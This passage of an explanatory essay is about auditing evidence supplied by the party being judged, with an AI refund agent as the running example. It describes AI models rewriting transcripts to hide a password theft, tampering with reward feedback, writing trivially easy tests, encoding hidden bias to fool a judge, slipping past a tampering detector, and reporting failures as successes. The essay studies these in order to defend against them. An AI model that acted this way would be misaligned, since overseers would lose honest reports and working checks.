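| 3 | 5514 | $25 | 7 × 377 + 5514 + 25 = 8178 | 178 |

The payment for order 5513 failed. If someone later changes the $0 to $60, the second fingerprint should be 437, which doesn't match the 377 in the log. The forger can replace the 377 with 437, but then the third fingerprint has to change from 178 to 598, and anyone who wrote down the 178 will notice.

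With the toy function, it is easy to change an entry without changing the fingerprints. Changing the $0 to $1,000 would leave all three the same, because only the last three digits count. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce numbers of up to 78 digits and are designed to make it infeasible to find a second entry with the same fingerprint.

A digital signature protects the chain from someone who recalculates all of it. The logging software signs each fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can make one. The secret key therefore has to stay off any machine the agent can reach.

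Ghosh, whose signed record of coding agents came up earlier, also tested what happens when an agent can edit the transcript that a judge reads. A scripted agent (a fixed program with no model) read a fake password, sent it out, and rewrote its transcript to hide both actions. A simple keyword-based judge missed the theft when it read the agent's copy but caught it when it read a copy kept outside the sandbox. The outside copy was enough to catch the theft without a signature, but the signature made tampering with the file detectable. When Ghosh deleted the records of the hidden actions from the signed file and adjusted its list of fingerprints to match, the file failed verification.

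Claude Sonnet 5.5 never edited its transcript in 40 runs of the same set-up, which is compatible with a true editing rate of up to about 9%. It also never opened the folder that held the transcript, so the runs provide little evidence of what a model would do if it noticed that it could edit its transcript.

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries in it, but not that every event has an entry. If the agent issued a fourth refund through an interface that bypasses the logger, the three entries above would still pass every check. Someone could also delete entry 3 from the end of the log. The first two entries would still form a valid chain, so an outsider would have to know that there should be three to notice the deletion. The logging software can help by sending the number of entries and the latest fingerprint to another department every hour.

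The best check on completeness is a count from a different system. In one of Ghosh's runs, a command sent two packets of data over the network, probably as part of a routine check for updates. Only a counter in the operating system revealed this. Similarly, the shop can compare the number of refunds in the log with the number in the payment provider's ledger.

A signed entry can also be false from the start. If the agent supplies the text "refund issued", the signature shows only that nobody has changed those words since they were signed. Whoever holds the key could write a new history and sign it. Ghosh acknowledges this weakness. Outsiders have only the researcher's word that the keys stayed where they should.

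### Raw comments beside the summary

Customers' comments need similar protection, because a summary is hard to check once the originals are gone. The shop should keep all 3,000 where the agent can read them but not edit them. Its software can also print ten randomly chosen comments under the agent's monthly page. At about 40 words each, they would roughly double the reading.

If 600 of the 3,000 customers had to chase their refund, at least one of the ten comments has an 89% chance of describing it. The head of support would then see the complaint in a customer's own words, even if the agent had reduced it to "some delays". The shop would still need the planted complaints for rare problems, because the ten comments have only about a 2% chance of including one about a stranger's address.

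### Models that work on their own evaluation code

Suppose the shop's agent also helps maintain the code that turns ratings into a score, and it proposes a fix that leaves out conversations tagged "abandoned" because they "contain no outcome". If this excluded 1,000 dissatisfied customers, it would raise a correct 70% to 77.8%, just as failing to invite them did. A busy reviewer might find the change sensible, and it might even be an honest mistake.

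AI developers face the same problem. In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, and also to analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic writes that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, could in principle influence the systems that measure it. It also warns that staff in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

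Anthropic judged that the risk wasn't significant for Opus 4.6 because it considered dangerous goals unlikely in models trained by its current methods and had found no evidence of them in this one. The second reason is partly circular if the search for evidence relied on infrastructure that the model had helped to repair, but only partly, because Anthropic also used outside testers and consulted external experts.

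Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model separately claims that the model was unable to undermine the alignment assessment. One reason it gives is the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. That reason will weaken as models become more reliable, so a developer would have to make the argument again for each new model.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who objected that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models were doing so much of the evaluation. The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluator models came largely from the same family as the model they were evaluating, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

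Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 later rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. This weakens the argument that models can work on evaluation code because they lack bad goals, though it isn't evidence that any model tampered with that code at Anthropic. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

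Training can also teach a model to weaken its own tests. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a small Gemini model write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on how many of the tests it passed.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same right answer. Code that ignored most of the problem could then earn a high reward. The researchers found this by running the code on separate, high-quality tests, where it did badly. They had started with a prompt that described the model as a "bad programmer", to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected training in subtle ways. The results therefore show that a model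 can learn to weaken its tests, but not how readily a current model would.

The shop should let the agent propose changes to evaluation code but not approve them, edit stored results or read the answers to test questions. Before approving a change, a person can run the old and new code on the same 100 hand-scored conversations and ask for a reason for every score that changes. In the example, the new code would drop the conversations tagged "abandoned", and the reviewer would see that nearly all of them had ended badly.

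This takes time, and Anthropic's staff turned to the model because they were short of time. It also doesn't help much if the reviewer can't follow the code. The fixed set of 100 conversations is useful because a reviewer can judge whether a customer was satisfied without reading any code.

### An overseer with no stake in the score

The head of support has a satisfaction target and so, like the vendor, benefits from a flattering score. Even with a random sample and a signed log, the head of support could drop a bad month or stop the phone calls. The shop should give someone else control of the sampling program, the log's key and the list of measures that will decide whether the contract is renewed.

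It isn't easy to find someone with no stake in the result. The finance department doesn't have a satisfaction target, but it might prefer fewer refunds. A complaints manager from another part of the business may be a better choice, but will know less about refunds and will need the head of support to explain unusual cases.

Large developers have a version of the same problem. At Anthropic, an internal stress-testing team critically reviewed the capability report on Opus 4.6, independently of the teams that wrote it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then had the final say on which safety standard to apply. The review was therefore separate from the testing, but everyone who made the decision worked for a company that earns money from the release. An outside auditor would be more independent but harder to keep informed.

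### Decoupled approval

All the changes above protect the evidence from the agent. A developer can also change how training uses the evidence, so that tampering brings no advantage even if it remains possible. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose collecting feedback on an action chosen separately from the one the agent carries out. Let $s$ be the current situation and $\pi_\theta$ the agent's policy, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. Each round of training works like this:

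1. The agent draws an action $a$ from its policy, to carry out.
2. It independently draws a second action $k$, called the query, from the same policy. It doesn't carry out $k$.
3. The agent carries out $a$, which may interfere with the feedback channel.
4. A supervisor scores how good $k$ would be in situation $s$, taking its long-term consequences into account. This score is $\delta(s, k)$.
5. The training software receives a score $\tilde{d}$, which may differ from $\delta(s, k)$ because of what $a$ did, and updates the policy by adding this amount to $\theta$:

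$$\alpha\,\tilde{d}\;\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

The last term is the direction of change that makes $k$ more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A higher score therefore makes the query more likely in future, whatever the agent actually did.

A simpler safeguard would be to have a person score each action before the agent takes it, so that the action couldn't affect its own score. Uesato and colleagues use this for comparison but consider it impractical, because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. With decoupled approval, the supervisor can answer later, but the feedback may be corrupt by the time it arrives.

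To see why the method can work with corrupt feedback, suppose the support agent can explain a failed payment honestly or edit the ratings database. The supervisor gives an honest explanation a score of 1 and an edit 0, but each edit adds 5 to the next score the database receives. At first, the agent chooses each action half the time.

| Action carried out | Action in the query | True score | Recorded score |
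|---|---|---|---|
| Honest explanation | Honest explanation | 1 | 1 |
| Honest explanation | Editing | 0 | 0 |
| Editing | Honest explanation | 1 | 6 |
| Editing | Editing | 0 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the agent gets feedback only on the action it carried out. Honesty scores 1 and editing scores 5, so the agent learns to edit. With decoupled approval, all four rows are equally likely. Scores average 3.5 for queries about honesty and 2.5 for queries about editing, so honesty keeps its true advantage of one point. The advantage would be the same if the agent edited the database 90% of the time.

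The mathematical argument is short. Suppose tampering adds an amount $c_{s'}$ that depends on the situation $s'$ after the action, but not on the query. Because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the tampering adds

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = 0$$

to the average update. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the possible queries must add up to one, so they can't all rise together. This holds only on average. A single update can still reinforce tampering, as when the last row of the table comes up.

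The guarantee depends on tampering raising all scores equally. Suppose that editing the database adds 5 only to scores for queries about editing. If the agent edits with probability $p$, honesty scores 1 on average and editing scores $5p$, so training favours editing only if $p$ exceeds 20%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method often works while such self-serving actions are rare, but they don't prove it. If tampering replaces every score with the same number, the agent can't learn anything from the feedback.

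The other main assumption is that the supervisor's scores are accurate. Judging an action nobody took can be harder than judging one whose results are visible, because the supervisor has to imagine what would have happened.

### Results in a simulated building

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D environment where an agent collects apples. The environment stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change its own score by pushing or throwing the blocks. The best strategy is to collect the small apples, then step on a sensor that opens the door to a large one. The researchers recorded tampering whenever the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

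| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
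| Feedback the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning and policy gradients are two standard ways to train an agent, and the update formula above is for policy gradients. The best version of decoupled approval disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent whose feedback was out of reach, which had nothing to gain from tampering but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes.

Much of the improvement came before decoupling. The approval agents learned from a judgement of each action by itself, with no credit for later rewards, so they had no reason to look for the blocks. They did tamper when they came across them. Decoupling cut this remaining tampering by more than half.

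The detector fired in 98% of episodes with an agent that had trained without it. But an agent that trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes. This is another reason for a shop to keep its planted complaints and invented conversations out of training, and to use them only to decide whether to deploy a version.

These agents trained for about 100 million steps, and their approval scores came from another network trained with access to the true rewards. A business couldn't pay people to give nearly that many scores, and human scores would be less accurate.

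### Use with language models

No one appears to have published a language model trained with decoupled approval as Uesato and colleagues defined it. Some common practices come close. For example, when paid annotators compare two draft replies that no customer will receive, neither draft can alter the world before the annotator judges it. But a draft can still mislead the annotator in its own favour, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

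The nearest direct descendant is MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested on the model that wrote its own tests. Ordinary training adds up the rewards from the current step and all later ones. MONA rewards each step only with

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Writing an easy test brings no extra reward, because the points for passing it come in a later step. The model trained this way earned lower scores on its own tests than the ordinary one but did better on the separate ones.

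A second experiment shows how training on outcomes can undo the protection. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more negatively and to use that tone in its decisions.

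The researchers then tried an alternative that they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model, which was no longer being trained, and used the result of its decision as the approval score. The trained model began encoding nationality in the tone again, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. A shop would have a similar problem if it used an independent model to judge cases from the agent's notes, because the agent could still learn which wording produced a good verdict.

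Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer approving plans based on whether they look good beforehand, and criticise the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues propose. They argue that training on outcomes can reward strategies that no overseer understands. The shop can reconcile the two positions. It needs outcomes to find out whether customers got their money, but the vendor doesn't have to train on the same survey, and training can't adapt the agent to a survey it doesn't use.

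MONA wouldn't solve the shop's main problem either. It removes only the incentive for schemes that take several steps, and a false promise earns approval immediately with a single message. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first. To discourage false promises directly, a developer could show draft replies, before any customer responds, to a reviewer who can see the payment error.

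### Objections to the redesign

Random invitations help protect privacy by reducing the number of people the shop contacts from 6,200 to 500, but permanent logs make it harder to delete a customer's data. If the chain contains the customer's words, deleting them means the fingerprints no longer match. The shop can instead store the words separately with a random number, and put only a fingerprint of the two in the chain. The random number prevents anyone from identifying the words by trying likely sentences. The shop can later delete the words and the number without breaking the chain, but then nobody can check what that entry contained.

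The cost depends on the size of the business. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution, so 9,000 resolved conversations cost $8,910 a month, and 17 hours of phone calls are a modest addition. A shop with 200 refund conversations a month would get two or three answers from a 5% sample. Even if it invited everyone, its 50 answers would leave a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. It would do better to check all 200 refunds against the ledger and phone the customers whose payments are missing.

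An agent also has information the sampling program lacks, such as that a customer mentioned a death in the family or asked the shop not to write again. The agent should be able to flag such cases with a reason. A person should then decide whether to leave them out, and should report how many there were. If the shop leaves out 100 dissatisfied customers, a true score of 70% becomes only 70.7%. Leaving out 1,000 would distort the score as much as the "abandoned" tag, so the number of exclusions needs a limit. The agent's explanations can stay in the case file too, in a field that shows who wrote them.

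The hardest objection to answer is that the agent talks to customers before any neutral survey reaches them. Suppose it tells all 2,000 customers with failed payments that refunds can take a month. On the seventh day they are still content to wait, and a perfectly random sample again gives a score of 90%. Delaying the survey has not helped, even though the agent never touched the survey, the log or the code.

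Stating the outcome in the rating request, as suggested earlier, would help here too. The shop can also search the agent's messages for claims about waiting times and mentions of ratings. It should then look for satisfied customers whose refunds are missing from the ledger, and phone some of them to ask what the agent told them.

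## Auditing evidence supplied by the party being judged

The shop controls the chat platform, so it can take the rating requests and the log away from its agent. Many overseers don't have that control. A small client of a large vendor may get only a monthly dashboard, and a regulator may see only what a company sends. They have to audit evidence that the judged party collected, as regulators of factories, hospitals and nursing homes had to do long before AI agents existed.

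### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

One remedy comes from an experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Under an audit system that the state's High Court introduced in 1996, each plant with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the state regulator.

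The system had safeguards on paper. For example, an audit firm could lose its certification for inaccurate reports and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a plant could still shop around for a lenient auditor, and an auditor known for leniency could expect more work.

Auditors and plants told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants that stayed in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At the prices plants paid, auditors must often have reported readings they never took. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality.

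The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The plant, at whatever price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who repeats the measurements? | Usually nobody | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings |
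| What does accuracy earn? | Nothing extra | Higher pay, in the second year only |

The colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. For the second-year pay, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the college's for each pollutant, and divided it by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings (a measure of how widely they varied). They averaged these differences for water and for air, then averaged the two results:

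$$\Delta = \frac{\Delta_{\text{water}} + \Delta_{\text{air}}}{2}$$

A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the repeats on average. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so an auditor could overstate one pollutant, understate another and still score zero. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

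### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants in the ordinary system. The auditors there didn't expect a check, and the results had no effect on their pay. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would comply without looking suspiciously low.

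The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to roughly 6%. A change in auditors can't explain the drop, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at the same time in the second year, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself. Firms that skewed readings in favor of plants that paid them reported more truthfully when they received a fixed fee and knew they might be checked.

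About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey measured the plants' actual emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. The reform paid auditors but offered the plants nothing for cleaning up. The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A vendor is unlikely to respond this way if the shop would renew its contract whatever the audit found.

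The reformed plants all got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy started a year later, and the researchers have some non-experimental evidence that it helped by itself. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win business despite the checks. If nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, an honest auditor would lose money. An overseer who adopts only one part therefore can't count on an 80% improvement.

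The reform also left two gaps that matter for other audits. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls harder on the day of the visit. And about 30% of the plants under the reform filed no report in either year, much the same as in the ordinary system. Some of them had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. Repeating the measurements in the submitted reports can't show what the missing reports would have contained.

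Repeating a fifth of the work is enough to make extensive cheating risky. If each reading has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies one will usually escape detection. With five false readings, the chance that the colleges repeat at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and with ten it is 89%. A shop could use the same approach for judgements it can't check against a ledger, such as whether the agent explained the refund policy correctly. It could pay a reviewer a flat fee from a budget that neither the vendor nor the head of support controls, then have someone else judge a random fifth of the same conversations without seeing the reviewer's answers.

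### Hospital surveys and nursing-home stars

US hospitals have a reason to survey their happiest patients, because the government publishes the results of a national patient survey called HCAHPS. The survey's rules require the hospital or its contractor to draw a random sample of eligible patients and wait at least 48 hours after they leave before contacting them, whereas the shop let its agent choose whom to ask and when. Hospital staff also mustn't ask patients the survey's questions beforehand or encourage particular answers. The hospital still supplies the list of discharged patients, so an auditor should compare that list with another record, such as the hospital's bills. The rules have applied since the survey began, so there are no earlier scores from which to measure their effect.

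The US government changed the source of the evidence it uses to rate nursing homes. Medicare, the country's health insurance programme for older people, gives each home up to five stars. The staffing part of the rating once relied on a form in which the home reported its own staffing for the two weeks before an inspection. Since 2018 it has relied on daily hours from payroll records. The home still submits these records, but it also uses them to pay its workers, and an auditor can compare them with wages. The change protected only part of the rating, because homes still report much of the clinical information behind their quality stars, including falls that cause serious injury.

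### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers publish reports on the risks of their own models, based largely on their own tests. In autumn 2026, two of them began letting outsiders see more of the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it wants evaluators to examine that material and publish their conclusions.

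According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company, each under its own terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concerns whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Mowshowitz (2026),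 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, within an agreed scope |
| Length | No end date announced | Six weeks | Four months |
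| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models used only inside the company | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can disclose about those limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions |

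OpenAI also has some control over Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

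Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees show evaluators what they are missing, and objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Von Arx's point matters because evaluators can request only documents they have some reason to think exist. In the shop, an auditor who could talk only to people the vendor had approved might never hear about the "abandoned" tag.

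The restriction on Transluce could also matter a good deal. If the worst behaviour appeared only in a model that OpenAI hadn't released, Transluce couldn't publish it. The full report would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company would see the finding.

### What redaction removed

A company's right to redact a review is a poor guide to how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

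The next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, had a different outcome. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

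Jurkovic and colleagues had relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the later team saw extensive private data, so there was much more to redact even if Anthropic had become no more secretive. Greater access can therefore produce a better-informed verdict that outsiders are less able to check. They have to rely on trust in METR and on the table where it lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, while the support agent's monthly summary has no such table.

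Access to the private material also let METR compare it with Anthropic's public statements, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

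"Not yet by a factor of 2" would be true whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. A result of 1.97 also deserves a closer look because it is just under a round number, like Gujarat's readings just under the legal limit, although in this case the private report openly discussed the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

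### How independent the evaluators are

These arrangements make only some of the changes that the Gujarat reform made. The companies still choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve the individual staff that Transluce sends. Payment is more independent of the companies. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Both depend on the companies for access and computing.

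Access that the company can withdraw can create the same pressure as a fee. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't be one, partly because any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and compares this with the stricter rules for accountants.

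METR's record suggests that it does not just tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access later that year. METR also published two versions of the review, one of the report as it first received it and one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends the original version to readers. If an auditor publishes only a review of the corrected report, readers cannot learn from it what the company wrote before anyone objected.

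One example of an AI company tolerating criticism doesn't establish how it would respond to a finding that threatened a major release. In Gujarat, a plant couldn't dismiss its auditor. An AI company could make a similar commitment by fixing in advance how long an evaluator has access and letting an independent body choose the next evaluator.

An auditor can also be too close to the company it audits in other ways. Mowshowitz points to a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. The work may be valuable, but an outside overseer should give it less weight as an audit.

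In an earlier review, METR relied on three kinds of private evidence from Anthropic: existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR can test some of Anthropic's claims against this material, but no second team checks a random part of METR's work, as the engineering colleges did for Gujarat's auditors. Two evaluators who drew their conclusions independently from the same private data would give outsiders a reason for confidence that doesn't require them to see the data, though a second team may seem excessive with six people in the building.

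### Logs and monitoring under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the business that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs once customers are using it, which is called post-market monitoring.

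The law therefore leaves the evidence with the parties whose conduct it would reveal. A regulator can demand the logs but has to know when to ask, and after six months they may no longer exist. Automatic recording also doesn't prevent later changes to the logs, as the signed logs described earlier are meant to.

The Act originally scheduled most of these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit, so a business should check the current date before relying on them. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the shop would have to secure the same rights by contract, including a copy of the logs, a minimum period for keeping them and notice of any change to what they record.

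### How far the comparison with factories goes

Gujarat's auditors skewed their readings in the plants' favour because they wanted to be hired again. An AI agent has no career or fee to protect, but training on scores can favour similarly flattering outputs, as it did with the booking agent that reported failed bookings as successful. The people around the agent also have ordinary motives for wanting good results. Its vendor, for example, is in a similar position to a plant that employs its own auditor.

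An audit firm can read a letter about a new pay scheme and behave differently at its next visit, but paying a model's vendor more for accuracy doesn't change the model's behavior until the vendor retrains it or changes its instructions. Instructions can work quickly. Ghosh's notices about a coming review, for example, reduced cheating. A shop could test its own agent by mentioning a coming check in a random half of its cases, then checking all of them. If the agent's reports are accurate only when it has seen the notice, results from announced checks will overstate how reliable it is when no check is announced.

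The auditors also had competitors. The pay scheme could rank dozens of firms because their readings varied in accuracy, and one firm's bad habits didn't affect every plant. A shop usually has a single agent, whose mistakes may recur in every case note. With no other agents to compare the agent with, the shop needs a fixed standard, such as no more than one unsupported claim in a hundred.

Gujarat's auditors measured each plant on about three days a year, and emissions could change in the ten days before a college repeated the reading. A difference between the two readings at one plant could have an innocent cause, so the comparison is most useful as an average over many readings. Entries in the shop's payment ledger don't change over time, so a single mismatch between the ledger and a case note shows that the note is wrong.

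AI companies' risk reports are in a much weaker position than either. A college could measure a chimney again because everyone agreed on what to measure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims which an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra worries that the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". METR found the same difficulty in practice, since much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

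The Gujarat results are therefore a good guide for claims with a definite answer, such as whether a refund arrived, whether an agent opened a file, or what share of customers received a survey. Independent auditors can also check the inputs and reasoning behind a conclusion such as "the risk is low", but two honest auditors may still disagree about it. That strengthens the case for publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that more people can debate it.

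### Questions to ask about any supplied dataset

An auditor who receives a file from the party it describes can learn a lot before doing any statistics.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What complete list can I compare this with, and who keeps it? | Nearly a third of Gujarat's plants filed no report, and the vendor's file of 1,550 ratings omits 8,450 customers |
| Did the supplier know which cases or days I would check? | A plant can run cleaner on the day of a visit, and an agent can take more care with a customer who will get a survey |
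| Does anyone keep the same information for another purpose? | Payroll records and payment ledgers exist whether or not there is a rating |
| Can I pick a random part and have someone measure it again? | Without repeats, a report costs less to invent than to produce |
| What did I request and not get? | The answer belongs in the audit report, with its effect on the conclusion |
| Would the wording still be true if the number were very different? | "Not yet by a factor of 2" covers both 1.2 and 1.97 |
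| Who can replace me, and what would I lose by reporting bad news? | Future access can matter as much as a fee |
| Who will act on a bad result? | Gujarat's dirtiest plants had penalties to fear |

Plotting the results against any target is also worthwhile. Suppose the vendor's contract requires 85% satisfaction, and four monthly scores, each from about 1,550 answers, are 85.2%, 85.6%, 85.1% and 85.4%. Even if the service never changed, chance would move each month's score by up to about 1.8 points either way. Four scores would fall within half a point of one another only about one time in 50. Unless there is an innocent reason, such as a dashboard that averages over several months, the auditor should ask for the individual ratings and find out whether anyone stopped sending invitations, or started excluding conversations, once the score passed 85%.
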